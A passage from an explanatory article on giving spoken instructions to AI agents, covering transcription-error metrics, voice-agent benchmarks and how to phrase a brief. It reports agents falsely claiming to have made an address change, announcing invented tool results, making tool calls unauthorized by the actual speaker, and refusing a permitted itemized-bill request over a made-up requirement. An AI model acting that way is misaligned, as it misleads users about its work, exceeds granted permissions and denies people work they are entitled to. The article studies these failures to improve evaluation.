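Chiba and colleagues also tried two remedies. Contextual biasing gives the recognizer a list of terms from the user's files and screen, so that it is more likely to recognize unusual names. "Ontology repair" has GPT-5.4 restore punctuation and technical terms in the finished transcript when the context supports them. Neither helped consistently on WildClawBench. Parakeet gained about one point from each. Gemini's score rose to 43.15% with biasing and fell to 37.32% with repair, but these changes are close to the normal variation between runs.

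Repair did help when the workspace held plenty of relevant material. On 15 such tasks, which the researchers picked before seeing any results, it raised the agent's score with Parakeet from 40.60% to 52.45%. A repair tool is much more likely to correct a wrong filename when it can look up the real one.

### Why word error rate misleads

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This measure counts every word equally. If the consultant says "Move my Chicago trip to Thursday" and the recognizer drops "my", one word in six is wrong, but the agent can still move the trip correctly. If the recognizer writes "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday", the word error rate is the same, but the agent books the wrong flight. In a two-minute instruction of perhaps 300 words, one wrong filename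 gives an error rate of only 0.3%, even if it makes the agent work on the wrong file.

*Talk2Agent* proposes measuring how much the words lost from a transcript matter to the task. The researchers split the instructions for WildClawBench's tasks into 549 separate requirements, and a language model judges which ones survive in the transcript. They then use the benchmark's own grader to calculate what an ideal agent could still score.

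Suppose a grader gives an agent 0.5 for using the right file and another 0.5 for the right output format, but counts the format only if the file is right. An agent that gets both right scores 1, and one that gets only the file right scores 0.5. If the speech recognizer garbles the filename but transcribes the format correctly, an agent that uses the wrong file as a result scores 0, even if its output is in the right format.

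"Native projection" divides the score still available by the full score:

native projection = score with the surviving requirements ÷ score with all requirements = 0 ÷ 1 = 0

By this measure the instruction is now worthless, which is right if the agent has no other way to find the file.

"Shapley retention" instead gives each requirement its own share of the score and sums the shares of the requirements that survive. A requirement's share is its average contribution when the requirements are added one at a time in every possible order. If the file comes first, it contributes 0.5 and the format then contributes 0.5. If the format comes first, it contributes 0 and the file then contributes 1.

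- Share of the file: (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75
- Share of the format: (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The recognizer kept only the format, so Shapley retention is 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25. If it had lost the format and kept the filename, native projection would be 0.5 and Shapley retention would be 0.75. The word error rate would be the same in both cases if each mistake affected a single word.

Native projection estimates what the agent can still achieve, while Shapley retention measures how much valuable information got through, including information the agent can't use without the parts that were lost. The full versions of both measures also subtract any score that doesn't depend on the instruction, which is zero in this example.

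Chiba and colleagues compared the measures with the agent's scores on 50 tasks, each with ten kinds of input. They left out the benchmark's safety tasks because a transcript that loses a harmful instruction can raise the agent's score. Word error rate, reversed so that higher is better, had a correlation of 0.220 with the agent's score, compared with 0.399 for Shapley retention and 0.466 for native projection. Squaring these correlations shows that word error rate accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores and native projection, the best measure, for about 22%.

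A developer choosing between recognizers may not need the new measures. When the researchers averaged over all the tasks for each kind of input, the best existing measure had a correlation of 0.916, slightly higher than either new measure, while word error rate reached only 0.514.

Across the 50 tasks, repairing Parakeet's transcripts tripled native projection, from 7.73% to 23.24%, but the agent's score stayed at about 22.6%. Chiba and colleagues think the agent's other failures hid a real improvement in the transcripts. The measure may also overweight repaired details that this agent didn't need or could find for itself.

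### Models that take the audio directly

A model that works directly from sound might keep information that a transcript loses. *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOWIS, a dataset for testing how well such models follow spoken instructions. It covers nine tasks, such as translation and summarization, in 11 languages. Each task has ten versions of the instruction in each language, from formal to chatty. Nineteen people recorded them on their own phones and laptops, giving 3 hours and 17 minutes of audio. Researchers can pair the recordings with existing benchmarks and compare spoken instructions with the same instructions in writing.

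Both models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal, did better with written instructions whenever the answer was text. Qwen's quality score for translating speech fell from 80.2 with written instructions to 68.6 with spoken ones. Phi often failed to follow spoken instructions at all. Its word error rate for transcription rose from 17% to 332%, which can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. When the answer was speech, which only Qwen could produce, written and spoken instructions worked about equally well.

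Poor audio doesn't seem to explain the gap. Whisper transcribed the recorded instructions with a word error rate of about 13%, and the error rates did not correspond to how well the models performed. The models did worst on informal and very short instructions, which is a problem for voice because people often speak that way. But both models are small by current standards. In the OSWorld tests, Gemini processed the audio directly and came within three points of the score with text input, so newer models have probably closed much of this gap, at least in English.

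### Spoken wording and dictation cleanup

Even a perfectly accurate transcript reads like speech. People say "um", start again, and string facts together with "and". Many dictation tools now use a language model to tidy the transcript. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) measured how much spoken phrasing and this tidying each reduce models' accuracy. They worked only with text, altering the written questions from six benchmarks to resemble speech, cleaned-up speech or careless typing. Then they compared how often five models answered the original and altered questions correctly.

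| Change to the written question | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversational speech, with fillers | −7.4% |
| The same, with fillers removed | −7.6% |
| Prepared speech, as in a talk | −4.1% |
| Speech with its wording tightened, in the same order | −7.0% and −8.1% (two rewriting models) |
| Speech compressed into a concise question | −24.1% |
| Typing errors, average of six kinds | −3.0% |

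The six spoken versions caused an average loss of 9.7%, compared with 3.0% for typing errors. Compression raises that average substantially; the average loss for the other five is 6.8%. The six-version average also combines what a person might say with what a cleanup tool might do afterwards. Speaking alone caused a loss of 4% to 7%, depending on how carefully the simulated speaker talked.

Removing the fillers did not help, which is surprising because that is the most obvious thing for a dictation tool to do. Adding fillers to a clean written question did lower accuracy by 4.4%, but speech also changes how sentences fit together, and deleting "um" doesn't restore the original structure. One arithmetic question concerns two DVDs, already played 356 and 135 times. The written version states that "a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks", and the model worked out how many plays each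 disc had left and added the results to get the right answer, 1,509. In the spoken version, the same fact came in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied the limit of 1,000 to both discs together and answered 509.

Hu and colleagues classified 20 such failures by hand. In 11, the model had misread or dropped one of the facts, and in 5 it had lost track of the final question. It made no arithmetic mistakes in any of them. In 3 others, the rewriting had changed the meaning of the question.

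Changes of meaning matter most for the compressed version, which made the average question much shorter than its written form and rearranged its parts. In a check by a language model, only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning. Counting only those questions reduced the loss from 24.1% to 14.9%. Compression therefore sometimes changed the request, and it made questions harder for the models to answer even when the meaning stayed the same.

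The difference between speech and typing appeared in arithmetic and programming, where the model has to work out an answer, but not in multiple-choice questions. An agent's work is more like arithmetic and programming. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem. When the researchers let one model, Qwen3-8B, reason before answering 164 arithmetic questions, it recovered from nearly all the typing errors, but its loss from conversational speech fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and its loss from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5.

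These percentages are not a reliable guide to how today's leading agents would perform. The five models have roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count gives a rough measure of a model's size. Hu and colleagues tested no frontier model, and they asked single questions in English instead of giving an agent tools and a task. They also simulated the changes, using a language model with 7 billion parameters to write most of the "speech" and do most of the "cleanup". A commercial dictation tool with a stronger model might preserve more of the meaning.

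*Talk2Agent* offers a hint about newer models. Its WildClawBench agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 40.75% with the original instructions and 36.39% with the scripts for speaking, which contained no "um" or false starts. That is a relative loss of about 11% before any speech recognition, but the scores varied enough between rounds that the true loss could be much smaller. The drop in Gemini's score after GPT-5.4 repaired its transcripts is equally uncertain, though it doesn't support the assumption that a stronger model always repairs transcripts well.

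### What an interface can do

The simplest protection is to show the transcript and wait for the user to send it. The consultant would probably notice "Tuesday" if she saw it. The evidence that editing brings speech up to the level of typing is weak, but she can't catch a mistake in a transcript she never sees. Checking uses up some of the time that speech saves. In the experiment by Foley and colleagues, sentences with corrections took 25.4 seconds on average and those without took 14.7, across speech and typing together. An interface could make checking quicker by highlighting dates, names and amounts, because errors in those are the most likely to make an agent do the wrong thing.

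Users should also be able to type the parts that must be exact. In Claude Code, the user can dictate half a sentence, type a filename at the cursor, and go on speaking. Anthropic also gives the recognizer the names of the current project and code branch as hints. Such hints are easy to supply, but the mixed results for biasing in *Talk2Agent* suggest that they can't replace typing a name or choosing it from a list. The visually impaired programmers who tried *LipCoder* (2026), a toolkit for coding by voice, valued generating code by speech but also asked for a mix of speech and text.

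Dictation tools should not rewrite a request without showing the user. Hu and colleagues advise developers to remove as few hesitations as possible and leave the structure unchanged. If a tool does more, it can show the changes before sending them, or let the user ask for a cleanup, as GitHub does in Copilot CLI. Suppose the consultant says, "Thursday, unless the only direct flight is on Wednesday." A tool that shortens this to "Move trip to Thursday" changes the meaning of her request. Keeping her original words alongside the cleaned-up version would let the agent notice the condition.

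None of this works as easily when the user can't look at a screen. A driver or a blind programmer has to hear the transcript, and listening to a long request is slow. Several sighted programmers who tried *LipCoder* pointed out that reading is faster than listening. The system could read back only the details where a mistake would matter most, such as "Thursday, direct flights only", before it hands the request to the agent.

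## How often voice agents complete the task

Even if speech recognition correctly captures the consultant's request for Thursday, the agent has to find her booking, follow the airline's rules and change the right records, perhaps while she is still talking. Researchers measure how often voice agents complete such tasks by using software to simulate the customer.

### A simulated phone call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapts 278 tasks from an older test for text agents. In each task, a customer phones a shop, an airline or a telecom company to get something changed. The researchers specify what the customer wants and knows, fill a database with orders or bookings, give the agent tools to read and change it, and record what it should contain at the end.

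The language model GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a text-to-speech system speaks them. The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, so both can speak at once, and the simulated clock stops while GPT-4.1 composes a line. After the call, a program compares the database with the answer key, and a language model checks that the agent gave the caller the required information. The agent gets no partial credit, so if a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address, an agent that handles the exchange but doesn't correct the address fails the task.

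The program checks the database because the agent's report of what it did may be false. In one failed call, the agent told the customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without using any tool. A real customer would probably have hung up satisfied, and a reader of the transcript would have seen nothing wrong.

Some earlier tests had no caller who could respond. VoiceAgentBench, which Jain and colleagues published in October 2025, used fixed recordings to test whether voice assistants could use tools. If an agent heard "Move my Chicago trip forward a day" and asked which day the speaker meant, it would get no answer. VoiceAgentBench did include multilingual and safety tasks, whereas τ-Voice is only in English.

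### One success or four in a row

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt. Someone who relies on an agent every week also needs to know how often it succeeds every time. The chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed is written pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore get four in a row right about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

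Real attempts are rarely that independent, because an agent tends to handle some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 is still 60%, but its pass^4 is (0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴) ÷ 2, or about 33%. Researchers have to repeat the tasks to distinguish this agent from one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task.

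The similar-looking pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, pass@4 is 97%. This measure may be useful when someone can pick the best of four drafts, but it is less useful when failed attempts have consequences, such as booking the wrong flight.

### Results from early 2026

GPT-5, working in text and reasoning before it acted, completed 85% of the τ-Voice tasks. Ray and colleagues compared it with three voice agents released between December 2025 and February 2026.

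| Voice agent from | Tasks completed, clean audio | Tasks completed, realistic audio | Responsiveness | Latency | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 69% | 1.14 s | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 100% | 0.90 s | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 83% | 1.15 s | 84% | 57% |

"Clean" calls had telephone-quality sound, American accents and a caller who never interrupted. The realistic calls added background noise, lost audio, other accents, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people. On clean calls, the best voice agent was 34 points behind GPT-5 but only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length before answering, which scored 54%. Much of the gap with GPT-5 therefore seems to have come from how well the agents reasoned.

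The last four columns describe how the agents handled the realistic conversations. Responsiveness averages how often the agent answers a caller's turn and how often it stops talking within two seconds of an interruption. Latency averages the delays before these two actions. The interruption rate is the share of the caller's turns in which the agent starts speaking too soon. Selectivity is how often the agent ignores sounds that need no response, such as an "mm-hmm", a cough or a comment to someone else in the room.

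OpenAI's agent answered everything, including nearly everything it should have ignored, which gave it a selectivity of 6%. If the consultant told her taxi driver "yes, that's fine" while the agent was describing a more expensive flight, the agent would very likely react in some way, though Ray and colleagues did not measure whether an agent would act on such a remark. Responsiveness and selectivity need to be read together, because an agent could score perfectly on the first by answering every sound, or on the second by never speaking.

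The call about the jigsaw puzzle, which Google's agent handled, has examples of these errors. Eight seconds in, the agent interrupts the caller with a hello after the words "First, I ordered". A minute later, the caller cuts in with "Jigsaw first". The agent correctly stops, but then stays silent for five seconds until the caller tries again. When the caller tells someone else, "Give me a moment", the agent breaks off its confirmation to reply, "Sure, take your time." Half a minute later, the agent talks over the caller's answer to a question.

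Bad timing rarely caused a task to fail, however. Two reviewers looked for the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. In 43 of the calls, text models had completed the task but most of the voice agents failed it even with clean audio. In the other 48, most of the voice agents completed the task with clean audio but not with realistic audio. The reviewers attributed the error to the simulated caller in 14 calls and to the agent in 77. Of the agent's errors, 29 were mistakes of logic, 26 were mistakes in transcription and 12 were inventions, such as the address change that never happened. The agent failed to respond in only 5 calls, and another 5 ran out of time.

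Many calls got stuck at the identity check. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and without the right name they couldn't do anything else.

### Accents, noise and interruptions

Ray and colleagues tested each difficulty separately in the shop tasks. With clean audio, the three agents completed 55% of them on average. Accents lowered the average to 44%, interruptions and other turn-taking behavior to 47%, and noise to 51%. With all the difficulties combined, the average was 38%.

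Accents affected some agents much more than others, which the average doesn't show. xAI's agent fell from 48% to 30%, OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, and Google's only from 45% to 44%. A company that tested xAI's agent only with American callers would have missed its worst weakness. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the researchers treat these results as indicative. Small differences may also be unreliable, since xAI's agent did 4 points better when callers interrupted, for no obvious reason.

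### Has voice caught up with text?

The scores in the table are already out of date. The best voice score on *τ-voice*, a test created mostly by employees of the customer-service AI company Sierra, rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the rise came in about two months, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 beat the previous best by 29 points. Sierra attributes the jump to adding explicit reasoning to the voice model. That explanation fits the reviewers' finding that logic errors caused at least as many failures as mishearing.

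*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on the English tasks on Sierra's public leaderboard, as of October 30. A voice agent now does about as well on this test as GPT-5 did in text, so the gap between voice and text is much narrower than it was.

The gap between voice and text may not have closed, because text models have improved too. GPT-Live-1 passes the hard part of a task to a text model. When OpenAI announced in September that GPT-Live-1 ranked first, that text model was GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than GPT-5. Measuring the current gap would require giving Astra the same tasks in writing. If Astra scored 95%, voice would still be about 10 points behind.

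The test has also changed. OpenAI's result is for "Tau3", or τ³-Bench, a wider set of tests that includes τ-Voice and a banking test in which agents search a company's documents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement mentions corrections to existing tasks, which could raise a score without any improvement in the agent. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first text version. GPT-5 scored 83% on the airline tasks in *τ-Voice*, so by then such faults can't have prevented agents from completing most of the tasks.

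A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. Sierra reports 67% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 on τ-Voice, but the research firm Artificial Analysis measured 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. This 15-point difference is larger than most gaps between competing models, so I would give little weight to a lead of a few points.

Companies also publish results that sound similar but measure something else. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 beat Advanced Voice Mode on the telecom tasks, but OpenAI used its own version of the test and its own simulated caller. In October, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) listed a "task success rate" of 94.8% for Grok Voice 3.0 and 87.4% for GPT-Live-1. Those rates appear to come from blind head-to-head calls run by Artificial Analysis. They favor Grok over GPT-Live-1, but they can't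 be compared with the 85% for text.

### A harder set of calls

A test becomes less useful for finding the best agents' weaknesses as they approach the top score. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) made the job harder in several ways in *DUPLEXWORLD*. They wrote 156 scenarios and used 144 of them to compare five commercial voice agents, running each at least five times.

Most scenarios are calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel company, a healthcare provider or a logistics firm. The agent's instructions leave out the company's detailed rules, so it has to look them up when they're needed. Records can change during a call without notice, and the agent detects the change only if it checks again.

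In the remaining scenarios, the agent guides a pedestrian through a grid of streets to a particular entrance. The agent has a map and an approximate location, but it has to infer from the conversation which way the pedestrian is facing because it has no tool for detecting this. The pedestrian also keeps moving, so "turn left" may be wrong by the time the agent has said it.

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest pass@1, at 49.0%, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 43.3% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live at 39.8%. One agent's score ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% depending on the setting, so a travel company would learn little about its own calls from the overall average.

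The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Grok, the best agent, reached the correct final state in 77.9% of its runs, but only 49.0% counted as successes. Bhosale and colleagues also required the right actions along the way, a reasonably efficient route in the street scenarios and, in some scenarios, the right statement or refusal. For example, an agent could enter the right refund in the database but give the customer a false reason for it. Checking only the database would miss the false reason, which the customer might later act on.

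Agents often failed by doing too little. The share of runs in which an agent did less work than the task required had a correlation of −0.85 with success. In street navigation, however, the agents that explored most reached the destination least often.

### When the user changes the request

In τ-Voice, tools return their results instantly, but real bookings take time, and people change their minds while they wait. *Joi-Bench-Task*, by He and colleagues at Tencent, includes this delay. In one group of scenarios, the simulated user makes five requests, and the tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to finish. While the tools run, the user may ask for one result first, withdraw a request or add a sixth. In another group, the user interrupts the agent's spoken report with a pause or a question, and the agent should then finish the report.

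The table shows how often each agent obtained and announced every result the user still wanted. The last column shows how much of a report the user never heard after interrupting with a question.

| Agent | No change | One result first | One request withdrawn | One request added | Report left out after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 90% | 85% | 90% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 61% |
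| GPT-Realtime-2 | 85% | 75% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80% | 60% | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 66% |

Adding a request lowered the average across the five agents the most, from 80% when the user changed nothing to 59%. The agents usually dealt with the new request, and three of them reported its result every time, but then they left out something the user had asked for earlier. If the consultant added "and get me an aisle seat" halfway through, she might hear about the seat but not that the hotel had no rooms.

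He and colleagues give a headline figure of 55% for the best agent, GPT-Realtime-1.5, which is lower than any of its rates in the table. That figure probably counts a scenario only if the agent handled all three kinds of change. Each percentage in the first four columns comes from 20 conversations, so one conversation changes it by 5 points.

GPT-Live-1 was much better than the others at resuming an interrupted report, but when a user withdrew a request, it still announced the unwanted result in 60% of cases. The test scored only what the agent said. If the consultant told an agent not to change her hotel booking, it could pass by not mentioning the hotel again, even if it had already canceled the room.

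Grok and Gemini sometimes made the worse mistake of announcing invented results after a change, in some cases before the tool had finished running. The agents' success rates for answering "how is it going?" ranged from 92.5% to 100%, but the researchers counted whether an agent replied, which is easier than replying accurately.

### Several people speaking to one agent

People in the same car, kitchen or meeting room may want different things. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of two to seven people sharing one agent. Each person has private goals, knowledge and permissions, and reacts to what the agent does. In one example, a parent has to reach the airport before ten and a child wants to stop at a park. The agent should check whether the detour leaves enough time and get the parent's approval.

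The researchers built 800 cases from 100 scenarios, about half of which involve tools. A session succeeds only if the agent handles every person's request properly, protects private information and leaves any records in the right state. Sometimes the right response is to refuse a request or to ignore a remark meant for someone else.

In the sessions with tools, GPT-Realtime-2 had the highest success rate, 65.4%, just ahead of Gemini 3.8 Live with 65.0%. Grok Voice 3.0 led the sessions without tools with 62.2%. The eight models with openly available weights, which took part only in the sessions without tools, all scored below 20%. Every agent that had any success did worse with larger groups. For the four agents tested with tools, success rates were a fifth to nearly a third lower in groups of four to seven people than in groups of two or three.

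In one failed session, Gemini 3.8 Live is the agent for five diners at a restaurant. Avery wants to split the bill equally, while Blake wants to pay for one entree and a tea. The system lets Avery look up the reservation and lets Blake set up an itemized bill. The agent first tries to look up the reservation on Blake's behalf, and the system refuses. The agent then acts as though Blake had no permissions and won't set up the itemized bill. Later it cites a missing list of "billable items", which the tool doesn't require.

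Meanwhile Cameron, who has no permission to use any tool, asks how many people the reservation is for. The agent mistakes Cameron for Avery and looks up the reservation twice under Avery's name. It answers Cameron but does not fulfill Blake's permitted request.

The lookups went through because the system relies on the agent to name the person asking and does not check the voice. Depending on the agent, 22% to 72% of sessions with tools included at least one tool call the actual speaker had not authorized. Many of these sessions still counted as successes because they ended in the right state. When Lin and colleagues disqualified them, GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell from 65.4% to 52.5%, Gemini's from 65.0% to 46.8%, and that of ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 from 50.0% to 26.0%.

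Hearing people separately solves only part of the problem. When the researchers had the simulated people speak one at a time, the success rate of MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best of the open models, rose from 19.4% to 26.8%. Telling the model who was speaking, to whom and what they wanted brought it to 31.4%. More than two thirds of the sessions still failed, so this model also had trouble reconciling what people wanted. A stronger model might gain more from the same help.

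### What the tests leave out

Real callers are more difficult than simulated ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is unusually patient and has a perfect memory. It also reads the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people, with natural hesitations and corrections, and pairs them with tasks that need several tool calls. The speech is more realistic, but a recording can't react to the agent. Sierra's *μ-Bench*, which shares its name with another test, is built from 250 real phone conversations but only measures transcription. The ideal test would use real people calling about real problems, but that is expensive and hard to repeat exactly for each new model.

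Most of these tasks also come from customer service, where the agent works for the company and has a small set of tools, a written policy and usually one correct result. The consultant's agent works for her, and would have to deal with an airline, a hotel and a restaurant whose systems nobody has prepared for it. The best flight also depends on preferences she may never have mentioned, such as how much extra she would pay to fly direct. Those are harder to specify in an answer key than moving a booking to Thursday.

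The longest calls are also short compared with much of the work people now delegate. τ-Voice and DuplexWorld stop a call after 20 minutes, Joi-Bench-Task after 8, and μ-Bench after 30. DuplexWorld's "all-day assistance" scenarios consist of guiding a walker to one destination and then to a second. He and colleagues describe another new test, APEX-Voice, as covering professional workflows and the documents they produce, which is closer to office work. None of the scores above indicates how often an agent would succeed if someone gave it a spoken instruction and left it to work for three hours.

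## Stating a goal, and when the agent should ask

Anyone who gives an agent a spoken instruction and leaves it to work for three hours has to settle details that a chat user can leave for the next message. Before the agent pays for the consultant's flight, it needs the exact date, a spending limit, instructions on what to leave alone and a way to tell that the work is done.

The agent can find some of this information itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The consultant's inbox shows which flight she booked. It may also contain the client's email about Friday, which would make Tuesday an odd choice. She doesn't have to repeat what the agent can look up, but nobody has written down that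 she dislikes connecting flights.

### A usable brief

Instead of "Move my Chicago trip forward a day", she might say:

> My client meeting in Chicago has moved from Thursday to Friday, so move the whole trip a day later. I want to fly out on Thursday instead of Wednesday, on a direct flight that leaves after nine. You can spend up to $250 extra in total, including change fees. If it costs more, ask me first. Don't cancel the old hotel room until you've booked the new one. Draft a note to my two colleagues, but don't send it, and don't write to the client. You're done when the airline, the hotel and the restaurant have all confirmed the new dates. Then tell me what it cost.

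| What she added | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The meeting is now on Friday | If Thursday's flights are full, the agent can't tell whether an early flight on Friday would do |
| Thursday instead of Wednesday | The agent takes "forward" to mean Tuesday |
| Direct, after nine | It books a cheaper flight that she would have refused |
| $250 in total, including fees | It accepts any fare difference, or counts the fare and forgets the fees |
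| Keep the old room until there is a new one | It cancels first, finds the hotel full and leaves her without a room |
| Draft the note, and don't write to the client | The client gets a message that she has never read |
| All three have confirmed | It stops after sending the restaurant a request, and reports that the dinner has moved |

The reason for the trip may be the most useful addition, because it helps with problems she didn't foresee. Strict limits can backfire if, for example, the only direct flight on Thursday leaves at 8:50. An agent that follows her words exactly will reject it, though she might happily get up ten minutes earlier. Knowing that the meeting is on Friday won't settle whether she would, but it does show the agent that being in Chicago by Friday morning matters more than the exact departure time.

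The condition for finishing also protects her from a false report. One voice agent that Ray and colleagues tested reported an address change it had never made. If she says only "Tell me when it's done," she could get the same kind of answer, but if the task ends with a confirmation from the hotel, she can ask to see it.

The brief is 107 words long. At the speeds Foley and colleagues measured when people composed sentences on a phone, it would take about 55 seconds to say and three minutes to type, not counting time spent thinking. Speech therefore makes a detailed brief much quicker to give, provided she has worked out what to put in it.

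### How people phrase their requests

Few people give a chatbot this much detail, and one dataset shows a trend toward giving less. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share publicly. Two language models labeled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The share of task requests that named the action the user wanted, such as "translate" or "summarize", fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025.

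Part of this drop comes from later messages in a conversation, where "Do the same for the rest" is enough. But the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Fragments and pasted text with no instruction together rose from 23.8% to 40.0% of indirect requests, in which the user neither gives a command nor asks for information. A user who would have written "translate this to English" in 2023 might write just "to English" in 2025.

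Šekrst and Karlić think that users have learned how much the model can infer. That is plausible, but ChatGPT also gained many new users in those two years, who may write differently. People who swap advice on prompting seem to show the opposite trend, based on the researchers' preliminary sample of prompts associated with the r/ChatGPT forum.

A fragment can be a clear request. An agent is unlikely to misread "Chicago, Thursday not Wednesday", even though it names no action, while "Move my Chicago trip forward a day" leaves the new day unclear. The study measured whether people named the action, but for delegated work the missing limits and preferences probably matter more. Still, leaving things out does little harm in a chat, where a wrong guess takes one more message to correct. With an agent, the same habit may leave someone paying for a hotel room they didn't want.

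### Does a fuller request help?

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of making the same request to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The "raw" version was short and vague, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe." The second rewrote the request using a checklist that covered the model's role or rules, the context, and the form of the answer. The third kept the vague request but told the model to ask three short questions before it started. Each version was run 24 times, and the answers were scored from 0 to 8 for completeness, correctness, clarity and whether they followed the requirements.

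| Task | Raw | Questions first | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.67 | 5.50 | 7.83 |
| Planning | 5.50 | 6.50 | 7.17 |
| Summarizing | 6.00 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Explaining | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.33 |
| All tasks | 5.67 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

The checklist added information to the request as well as improving its wording. The rewritten vacation request specified seven days, two adults, a budget of about $2,500 excluding international flights, art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving, none of which was in the raw request. The result therefore mostly shows that a model does better when the request states what the person wants. The researchers scored the answers themselves, knowing which version had produced each one. Each cell of the table covers only six runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

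Asking questions first helped some systems much more than others. Claude did about as well after asking questions (7.38) as with the checklist (7.25). Grok scored 5.38 on raw requests, 5.50 after asking questions, and 7.38 with the checklist. Ghosh reports that several of Grok's questions were relevant, but its answers then strayed from the task.

The instructions required every model to ask questions, so these scores can't show whether a model would have noticed on its own that something was missing. The scores also make the checklist look easier than it is. The checklist took only one message, compared with an average of 1.96 when the model asked questions, but someone had to think of the budget and the vegetarian food beforehand. Questions are most useful to people who wouldn't have thought of such details.

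Software can also write the brief. Peng (2026), in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, tested a tool that expands a single sentence into a specification of about 1,000 words, covering purpose, audience, timing, method, quantities and tone. The study used 60 writing tasks in Chinese, English and Japanese, with three models. On a five-point scale of how well the result matched the user's goal, the expanded requests scored about the same as handwritten specifications. In English, both scored 4.23, while the plain one-sentence requests scored 4.49. The plain requests also scored higher in Japanese, but lower in Chinese.

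Peng, who works for the company behind the tool, argues that the plain requests had an easier test because the judge, a language model, had to guess what their author wanted, while it checked the other results against a long specification. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the tool's result. A model wrote most of that specification, so a high score shows that the output matched the model's guesses, and nobody asked a user whether those guesses were right. Given the consultant's sentence, such a tool could produce 1,000 well-organized words about a trip on Tuesday. They would be useful if she read them first, but few people would want to listen to that much text.

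### What a question costs

An agent could avoid most misunderstandings by asking about everything, but then delegation would save no work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, treated the choice of whether to ask as a calculation. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was responding to the debate involving Shneiderman and Maes, and wanted to combine agents with interfaces that people operate directly.

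The paper's example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. LookOut analyzed the message a user had open and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and had the software choose the option with the highest expected value:

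expected value = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if the user doesn't)

With some invented values, the calculation works like this.

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the user wants help, acting is best because a question would be a small nuisance. If the user doesn't want help, an unnecessary question does less harm than an unwanted appointment. Acting and asking have the same expected value when p = 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user wants help. This gives p ≈ 0.86. By the same method, asking becomes better than doing nothing at p = 0.25. LookOut would therefore do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 86%, and act above 86%.

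The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user can delete an unwanted appointment with one click, the value of that outcome might rise from 0.0 to 0.4, and LookOut could then act at 67% confidence. An interruption during concentrated work would raise the threshold. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves. Few could have done this well by guessing at utilities, but many could notice that LookOut asked too often and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

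The consultant has already asked for help, so doing nothing is no longer a sensible option. That allows a simpler rule. Let p be the chance that the agent has understood her, C the cost of a wrong action and q the cost of a question. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it asks, it always costs her q. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × C > q

Suppose the agent is 95% sure and a question takes 15 seconds of her time.

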